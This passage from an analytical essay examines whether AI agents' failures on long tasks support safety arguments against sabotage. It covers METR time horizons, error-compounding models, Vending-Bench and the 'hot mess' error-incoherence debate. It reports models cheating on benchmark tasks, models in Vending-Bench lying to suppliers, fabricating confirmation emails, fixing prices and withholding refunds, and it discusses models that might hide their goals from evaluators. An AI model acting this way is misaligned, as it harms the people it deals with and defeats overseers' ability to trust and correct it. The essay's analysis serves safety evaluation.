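The table can't show the longest time horizon among all models that existed at each date, because METR publishes figures for only some public models and companies often use stronger models internally before release.

### Why the top of the scale is unreadable

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has too few long tasks. Even Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

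The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail more often than it succeeds. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any of them and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. For a model whose curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's, completing half of all 16-hour tasks gives a horizon of 16 hours, completing 60% gives 32 hours, and completing 70% gives 68 hours. Ten percentage points is about three tasks out of 31, so a few lucky runs or broken tasks can double the estimated horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported the resulting uncertainty for Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

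GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons have the same cause, but cheating also contributes. If METR counts a cheating run as a failure, the fitted curve drops, and if it counts the run as a success, the crossing point moves further past the longest tasks.

METR has since tried to extend the scale. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evidence on skills that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,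 and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks will make the scale usable again for a while, but they are expensive. Someone has to design them, and timing one skilled person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks. Relying on estimated times instead would add another source of error. METR's note on limitations reports a colleague's warning that systematic errors in the estimates for long tasks could distort how fast horizons appear to be growing.

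### Reasons H may be too high

An inability argument uses H as an upper bound on what a system can do, so it matters whether H is too high or too low. Much of the criticism of METR's measure is that it overstates what AI systems can do. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR's paper had already acknowledged. Programs score the results, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. No task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

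These differences matter more for sabotage than for ordinary office work, because even a few visible mistakes could expose a saboteur. A model can make a mistake on a programming task, read the error message and try again, but it could not do this freely while hiding from a security team. H is therefore probably too high for plans that depend on secrecy.

Automatic scoring adds a further bias. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. A program can also check the answers to METR's tasks, so they resemble what models have practised. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR had the overall quality of their work judged instead of using automatic tests.

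OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview five months earlier.

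In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with real work, using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He estimates that length at about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, and infers that the benchmark badly overstates what agents can do in real research.

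Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR times people who have never seen the task before, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, perhaps by as much as ten times, according to the estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI and Google are timing people who know their own systems, a job that takes an insider one hour could count as ten hours on METR's scale. That would account for most of Naam's gap and leave a factor of three or four. Naam also predicted the newest models' horizons from a general index of AI ability, because METR had not measured them. The gap is real, but METR probably overstates ability by less than the factors of 33 and 41 in Naam's comparison.

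L also has to be measured in the same unit as H. If someone estimates that a harmful plan would take a company insider 20 hours, the figure to compare with METR's H might be 100 hours or more. Comparing H with 20 hours would make the system look more dangerous than it is.

H also gives little information about skills outside software. When METR applied its method to other areas, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A plan that depends on such skills is limited by the model's weakest one, so the model's software horizon can greatly overestimate the length of plan it can complete.

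### Reasons H may be too low

Other features of the method make H an underestimate. METR excludes failed human attempts from its times, but when a person gives up after ten hours, that is evidence the task takes longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR also uses the geometric mean of human times, and an ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

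The choice of tasks may also affect the measurement. Benchmark developers mostly build tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two, so a benchmark can contain more of a model's weak spots than a fair sample of work would. An agent pursuing a harmful project, or a person directing it, could choose the kind of work agents do best. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs that involved writing code for running models. An average of the two would understate the danger of a plan that needed only the first skill.

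METR's treatment of cheating also points this way. When reviewers find that an agent got its score by cheating, they can mark the run as a failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. But an agent pursuing a harmful goal has no reason to follow the rules, and cheating can still achieve that goal. Some cheating would be useless outside the test because it only fools the scoring program, but some might work elsewhere, such as finding a way around a restriction. For judging danger, the right figure for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol probably lies between the one that counts all cheating as failure and the one that counts it all as success, but that range is too wide to be useful.

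The 50% threshold may be the largest source of underestimation. It is a sensible midpoint for comparing models, and METR can estimate it with far fewer tasks than extreme success rates would require. METR says in its note on limitations that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. If even 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. When many copies of a model can try a task, the relevant figure is the task length at which one attempt in a hundred succeeds. METR doesn't publish that figure, and its current tasks couldn't support an estimate of it.

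Some errors could make the estimated horizons either too long or too short. Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased group of people. ErnestScribbler estimated what would happen if the recorded human times were systematically wrong by about as much as one person typically differs from another. Horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time would barely change. Witkin's objection is therefore serious for estimates of the horizon on a particular date, but much weaker against the trend.

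For the inability argument, underestimating H is the dangerous error, because a developer may then release a system that can carry out a plan it was supposed to be unable to complete. Overestimating H may lead a developer to restrict a harmless system, which wastes money and time. An average over tasks like METR's, with an interval that can span a factor of ten, can support the claim that a model falls far short of completing a plan that would take months, but not the same claim about a plan that would take a few days.

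## Why do AI agents fail on long tasks?

METR's curve shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The inability argument holds only as long as the cause of failure persists. If agents fail because they lose track of their notes, a better scaffold could raise H within weeks, but if they lack some skill, H will probably not rise much until developers train better models.

Researchers have offered several explanations. Small errors may compound until they ruin the task. An agent may run out of working memory, or fail to notice its mistakes and recover from them. Long tasks may also demand know-how that models lack, in which case length is mostly a sign of difficulty. Developers may also have trained models on too few long tasks, which could cause any of the other problems.

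### Errors that compound

The simplest explanation treats a long task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a formula. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumes that an agent has the same chance, h, of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. These are the minutes a skilled person would need, as in METR's measure. To complete a task of t minutes, the agent has to get through all of them:

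p = (1 − h)^t

At the 50% horizon, H₅₀, this probability is one half. So (1 − h)^H₅₀ = 0.5, which means that 1 − h = 0.5^(1/H₅₀). Putting this into the first formula gives:

p = 0.5^(t / H₅₀)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, and H₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Claude Opus 4.5, with METR's original horizon of 289 minutes, would have a 0.24% chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work.

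In 2025 the half-life model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. It puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that means 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. The fit was worse for other models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, whereas the half-life model predicts about three times. For Opus 4.5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and METR measured 27.

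Even a good fit would be weak evidence that errors compound. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to maths problems and found that real models came close to it. But those problems often depend on one correct insight rather than a long series of steps that must all go right.

### A month of work on three curves

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute for an attempt that has got this far. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which adds a number, κ, that lets the hazard rate change during a task:

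p = 0.5^((t / H₅₀)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The analysis found κ below 1 for every AI model, which convinced Ord. Most AI models had a κ of about 0.6, which changed little as models improved, while people had a κ of about 0.37.

The choice of curve greatly affects predictions for long plans. The table shows what three curves predict for Opus 4.5, including on a task of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. All three give the model a 50% chance of success on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes. The Weibull row uses a κ of 0.6, and the logistic row uses the slope of 0.58 calculated earlier.

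| Curve | 80% horizon | 8-hour task | 40-hour task | 167-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 93 min | 32% | 0.3% | 4 in 100 billion |
| Weibull | 44 min | 39% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Logistic | 27 min | 43% | 22% | 11% |

For an eight-hour task, the curves differ by 11 percentage points, but for a month of work, the logistic estimate is about three billion times the half-life estimate. If 100 copies of the model independently tried a month-long plan, at least one would almost certainly succeed on the logistic curve. The chance would be about 26% on the Weibull curve and about 4 in a billion on the half-life curve.

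METR had no measurements at that length that could settle the matter, so the estimated chance of success far beyond the measured range depends on the choice of curve. The half-life model predicted the 80% horizon poorly, which counts against it. The logistic curve matched that horizon exactly, but only because the figure was used to calculate its slope. Ord reported that the logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but he slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. The two curves also disagree about very short tasks, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth of the logistic's.

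### Random slips and fixed obstacles

A falling hazard rate would weaken the inability argument, because an agent that got through the early part of a plan would become less and less likely to fail. Human performance seems to follow this pattern. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data pools people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

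Pooling tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 72% at one hour would give only 4% at ten hours, so the hazard appears to fall as tasks go on, even though it is constant within each task.

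In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a logistic or Weibull horizon curve, however precisely measured, can't rule out a hazard that rises during each task. Zhao therefore looked at repeated attempts at the same task. In the half-life model, the chance of succeeding twice at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long, because squaring 0.5^(t/H₅₀) gives 0.5^(2t/H₅₀). If the hazard falls during a task, succeeding twice should be at least as hard as succeeding once at double the length.

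In METR's original data, all five frontier models found it easier to succeed twice at a task than to succeed once at a task twice as long. This is evidence against a falling hazard, but it relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as the independence of attempts in separate batches. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao leaves open two explanations, that the hazard rises during a task or that human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI system.

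Other evidence favours the looser link between time and difficulty. For example, GPT-5 always completed some tasks and always failed others of similar length. Zhao also cites a finding by Fithian and a colleague that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Random slips would produce more mixed results, so much of the failure probably comes from obstacles that stop a given model every time. Extra copies of the model don't help with such obstacles, so the calculation for 100 copies overestimates the chances of plans that contain one and underestimates the chances of plans made up entirely of steps the model can do reliably.

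### Know-how, judgement and practice

A model may get stuck every time because it doesn't know something. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, which draws on its author's experience at METR, argues that missing expertise probably doesn't explain much of METR's results. Many of METR's long tasks come from specialised fields such as cryptography, but models seem to know those fields well. Missing expertise may explain more of their failures on large projects elsewhere.

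Poor judgement is another possible cause. A ten-line function either works or doesn't, but an eight-hour project involves many design choices with no obvious right answer. Long projects also require dividing up the available time and abandoning approaches that aren't working, but models are poor at estimating how long their work will take and often persist with a failing approach.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with transcripts of failures by a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much more often, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled in "messier" environments, where they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. The sample was small, and the paper presents these conclusions as impressions. Still, these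 weaknesses would make a secret plan harder to carry out, because such a plan offers little feedback until someone discovers it.

METR found far shorter horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software work, which also suggests that compounding errors are not the whole explanation. If agents had a fixed chance of failing per minute of human work, their horizon would be about the same for every kind of work.

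Training may explain why these weaknesses exist. Short tasks are easier for developers to make than long ones, and developers can train a model on many more short tasks with the same amount of computing. According to *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a model working for many hours is therefore in a situation unlike anything in its training. It also reads its own earlier mistakes and may go on to make similar ones. One reader replied that attempts at training tasks usually fit within the amount of text a model can process at once, so models never have to learn to keep notes.

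The author offers this account as a hypothesis, without an experiment to test it. If it is right, it weakens the inability argument, because nothing about the models would prevent improvement. Developers could lengthen H by paying for longer training tasks.

### Vending-Bench

METR's data mixes length with difficulty, because its long tasks tend to be hard as well. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, tried to isolate length in *Vending-Bench* with a very long job that is easy at every step: running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a program calculates each day's sales from prices, weather and the day of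 the week.

A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which usually takes five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's money plus the value of its unsold stock. Across five runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. The one person who tried the job, for five hours, scored $844. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, and in at least one run Sonnet sold nothing.

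Many runs went wrong after the same small misunderstanding. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its assistant to stock the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later that day, so the assistant reported an error. A person would have waited and checked again, but the agent took the error as proof of a serious problem.

In its shortest run, Sonnet wrote to executives about a "critical system failure" and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to carry on. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, eventually shortening its notice from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing actions it was about to take without using the tools to carry them out. A few agents recovered.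 Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

The original mistake was trivial, and none of the steps needed expert knowledge. Of the proposed explanations, these runs best support the idea that agents fail to notice and recover from their mistakes.

### Did memory explain the failures?

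Backlund and Petersson also tested whether limited memory was to blame. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The agents saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, along with notes they could save and look up. If the growing history had impaired the agents, their sales should have suffered while it was filling up. But Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, and its sales stopped after 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro's sales stopped after 25 days, and its memory was full after 111. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

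This is good evidence that a growing history was not the only cause. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because old messages start to drop out only once the memory is full, and sales stopped after that point for seven of the nine models. Nine averages are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

A separate experiment with GPT-4o mini is better evidence against forgetting as the cause. Agents with a memory of 60,000 tokens did worse than agents with 10,000, although results varied so much between runs that this comparison is uncertain too. The agents also made poor use of their notes, which a bigger memory would not have fixed. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never looked at one again.

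### What the newest models do

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. Agents run the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat them, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers go out of business and customers demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. Their score is their bank balance at the end of the year.

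The best models no longer go off course. Andon Labs found that they kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gives averages of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The earlier Grok 4.3 finished with $35.

The weakness that ruined runs in early 2025 had therefore largely disappeared from the best models within about 19 months. Better note-taking tools may account for some of the improvement, since Andon Labs also changed the test. Either way, agents' tendency to fail over a long run of simple steps was a poor basis for a lasting safety argument.

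Staying on task in a simulation doesn't guarantee success in the real world. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and run them for real money. A running tally showed 12 sales across 15 businesses, all of which had lost money. Many new businesses run by people also lose money at first, and the tally has no human group for comparison. But the result fits the view that agents still lack judgement after they stop drifting.

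Models that stay on task have also behaved dishonestly. When Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that the model avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices. In the September tests, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, it paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

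Some models also compete in an arena, where they run machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games, and Inc. Russia reported that it broke 11 agreements with competitors. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), published in October by the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had come third in the single-player test. It also reported that Andon Labs had found that Argon fabricated confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and ignored a customer's valid refund request because paying it would lower Argon's score.

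GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so dishonesty was not necessary for a high score. The models were also pursuing the goal they had been given, to finish the year with as much money as possible. Inc. Russia reported that the researchers acknowledged the models knew they were in a simulation. The suppliers were simulated too, and in the arena the supposed management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so lying was much easier to get away with than it would be under a security team's scrutiny. Still, models in these tests sometimes kept up a deception while successfully running a business for a simulated year, whereas Anthropic had argued in 2025 that unreliability would make long, secret sabotage fail.

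## Do scattered errors on long tasks show that a model has no stable goal?

When a system fails differently each time, as agents did in the early Vending-Bench runs, it can seem to have no stable goal. If that were true, it would be more reassuring than an inability to complete long tasks, because a system without a stable goal would not pursue a dangerous one even after it learned to complete such tasks.

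### The hot mess theory

In a blog essay, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of a superintelligent AI seizing power rest on an unstated assumption that such a system would be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal more consistently than any person or institution does. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they want incompatible things, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. According to his "hot mess" theory, more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

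He tested the theory on 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them compiled a list of 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence (one of the 14 did two of these tasks). He asked the coherence group to consider how well a single fixed goal could explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was free of "self-undermining behavior". Nobody ranked both qualities, and he did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

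In a survey by Sohl-Dickstein, one group ranked entities by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed sharply about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had understood the coherence question differently. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

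The survey mostly shows how a few people use the word "coherent". A simple creature is easier to describe as having one goal than a complicated one is. A surgeon who also raises children and plays competitive chess has no single goal, but she may pursue each of her goals very well. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged part of this problem, writing that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. The list of institutions has a further weakness, because an organisation can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded. The two qualities may therefore look opposed among famous organisations even if they are unrelated in general.

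Even if the theory is true, it doesn't make intelligent agents safe. Sohl-Dickstein suggested thinking of an agent's effectiveness as its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, an agent with 100 units of ability that applies 50% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 50. A less coherent agent that applies only 20% of its 1,000 units coherently has an effectiveness of 200, four times as much.

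### Splitting a model's errors

In 2026 Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues measured models' errors instead of relying on opinions. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than squared bias. They interpret errors that repeat as a sign of a misaligned model, and errors that vary as more like industrial accidents.

A programming example shows what the measure detects. Two agents attempt the same task many times, and two unit tests (automatic checks on a program) each score every attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

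| | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | always | never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | half the time | half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agents fail equally often, but agent A always fails in the same place. If an agent passes a test with probability q, its error on that test is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)², and its variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single test it equals q, the pass rate. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that an agent that has just failed a test would pass it on another attempt.

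Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (hard science) and MMLU (general knowledge). For each question they collected 30 answers, three with each of ten sets of worked examples. They let the Anthropic and OpenAI models assign probabilities to the options, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing.

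On SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs, the researchers ran each agent 30 times on each of 500 tasks and counted the unit tests it failed. They also collected 30 answers to each of a set of safety questions about matters such as the model's own survival or changes to its goals. In one version, they removed the answer options, converted the free-text answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how much those numbers varied.

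### What the experiments found

Error-incoherence rose with length in all of these tests, whether the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned or tasks by how many actions an agent took. In one of the most variable cases, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could produce this pattern. The researchers therefore compared the longer and shorter halves of the 30 answers to each question. The longer half was about as accurate, but its errors varied much more. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the four options, while a longer one can reach any of them, which would be a property of the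 questions and not of the models. A model may also reason longer because it is undecided between two answers.

METR's data suggest that scattered errors are less dominant on tasks that take people hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half of its attempts in the mixed group, its average error was 0.5 and its variance was 0.25 ÷ 3, or 0.083. Dividing variance by error gives an error-incoherence of about 0.17, so most of its failures were on tasks it failed every time.

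Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy MMLU questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 models mostly showed the same difference between easy and hard questions. The length of a model's reasoning predicted how scattered its errors were much better than its size did.

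Hägele and colleagues also built a toy version of a system that pursues a goal. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, on 20,000 runs of a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers measured how far from the lowest point it ended up. As models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

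This is small-scale evidence against the idea of a superb planner with the wrong goal. But every walk in the training data led to the right place, so the experiment couldn't show what a model learns when training steers it toward a slightly wrong target, which is where the worry about misaligned goals begins.

The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.009 and the error-incoherence to about 0.09. The researchers note that an agent can't do this with actions it is unable to undo. It can, however, average its decisions by considering the same choice several times before acting.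 Scattered errors therefore depend partly on how much computing an agent uses, which makes them weak evidence about its nature.

Hägele and colleagues noted that they did not test why longer work produces more scatter, and that their measure needs a known right answer, which limits its use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. They divided bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They thought the gap was negligible in their tests. Where it is not, they worried that it would become the main source of error, because the other kinds of error shrink as models improve. METR's findings about cheating may be an early example, since training that rewards a passing score also rewards one obtained dishonestly.

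### Objections to the hot-mess reading

The forum user RobertM set out the main criticisms in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. His basic complaint is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost never errs, yet its error-incoherence is above 0.99. In the programming example, an agent that passes a test 99 times out of 100 scores 0.99, and a broken one that never passes scores 0. A reader who takes a high score to mean that a system is too muddled to be dangerous would wrongly judge the reliable agent to be the less dangerous of the two.

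Varied behaviour can also be skilful. One commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random. The safest way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, with each move equally likely, and a player who does this would score as highly incoherent on a measure that counts variation as error.

Repeated errors need not come from a wrong goal either. RobertM made this point about the toy experiment, where the smallest models missed the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't follow the path to it. The same holds for the tasks that GPT-5 always failed. A model that fails a cryptography task six times out of six probably lacks a skill, and its failures aren't evidence of a hidden aim. So neither bias nor variance is a good measure of whether a model has misaligned goals.

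RobertM also objected that the paper all but assumes away deceptive models. A model with a hidden goal would have no reason to reveal it in a science quiz. It would answer as well as it could and make the same scattered mistakes as any other model, so its errors would look incoherent and harmless while researchers were measuring them. The experiments measure how a model fails at the task it was given, not whether it also has some other aim.

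RobertM was equally critical of a theoretical argument in the paper. Hägele and colleagues describe language models as dynamical systems, whose state changes step by step according to fixed rules. Only a tiny fraction of possible dynamical systems work steadily towards a fixed objective, so the researchers infer that nobody should expect AI systems to become such optimizers without considerable effort. In a reply that RobertM quoted, which it had written for him, Claude Opus 4.5 argued that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare, yet language models do both. Developers train models towards useful behaviour rather than picking systems at random, and they are now making a considerable effort to train models that reliably finish long and difficult projects.

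RobertM thought the paper also overstated its results on model size. In the Gemma 3 experiments, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

Another commenter defended part of the paper's reasoning. A model with great general skill and the wrong goal would keep using that skill to serve the goal, so its failures should all be in the same direction. Scattered failures therefore make it somewhat less likely that a model is of that kind. The commenter thought a well-calibrated summary would call the work "extremely weak evidence" that far more capable AI will be prone to confusion more than to scheming. That seems about right, because the argument works for a model that openly pursues its goal during the test but fails for one that has a reason to wait.

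### The reply and the change of term

Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism in a reply under RobertM's post. They agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. They also thought that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term for what they had studied. They said they had not studied two other kinds of coherence, namely how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble each other.

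Consistency within a single attempt matters more for long plans than consistency between attempts. An agent could settle on a different harmful aim in each of 30 runs and stick to it until the run ended. Its behaviour would vary greatly across the runs, but any one of them could still do damage. The commenter who defended the paper doubted that such an agent could exist for long, since an agent that picks its aims at random is liable to pick new ones later. Whether it does may depend on something as simple as whether it writes its aim down.

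Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" throughout their revised paper. In their revised blog post, they report an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and the consistency of its errors. They had written that the results "are evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, and they now call the results "a piece of evidence" for this. They regard the link between long tasks and scattered errors as their most robust finding. They still conclude in the paper that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably not correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. That is a reasonable forecast about mistakes, but it does not follow that the systems making them will have no stable goals.

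### Can agents hold on to a goal?

Researchers can study goal stability more directly by giving an agent a goal and trying to make it depart from that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, placed agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The market included a group of stocks suited to each goal. The researchers measured departures from the assigned goal, which they called goal drift, by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% when under pressure had a drift score of 0.2.

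In some runs, news articles and emails from stakeholders argued for the other goal, although no message told the agent to change. When the assigned goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both scored above 0.9. Adding two sentences to the prompt to remind the agent that profit was its only goal and tell it to spend its whole budget on that nearly eliminated the drift.

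Other runs told the agent to pursue the opposite goal for a while, as a means to its real one, and then to switch back. This was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens, and in 240 runs it never drifted in what it bought. Its only lapses were failures to sell some of the old stocks. This is the same model that abandoned its vending machine and reported a cybercrime. That it could lose track of a simple business and still hold on to a goal suggests that long-horizon coherence and goal stability are separate properties in practice as well as in theory.

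The researchers also asked the agents to state their goal at the end of some runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini had therefore taken on the goal it had just been pursuing, rather than failing at random. The test offered only two goals, so any departure from one had to move the agent towards the other, but the agents' own statements are also evidence that the errors were not random.

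To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase of trading with filler text of the same length. Drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they filled the history with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples. They concluded that agents copy patterns they see in their own history, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

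### Newer models and inherited drift

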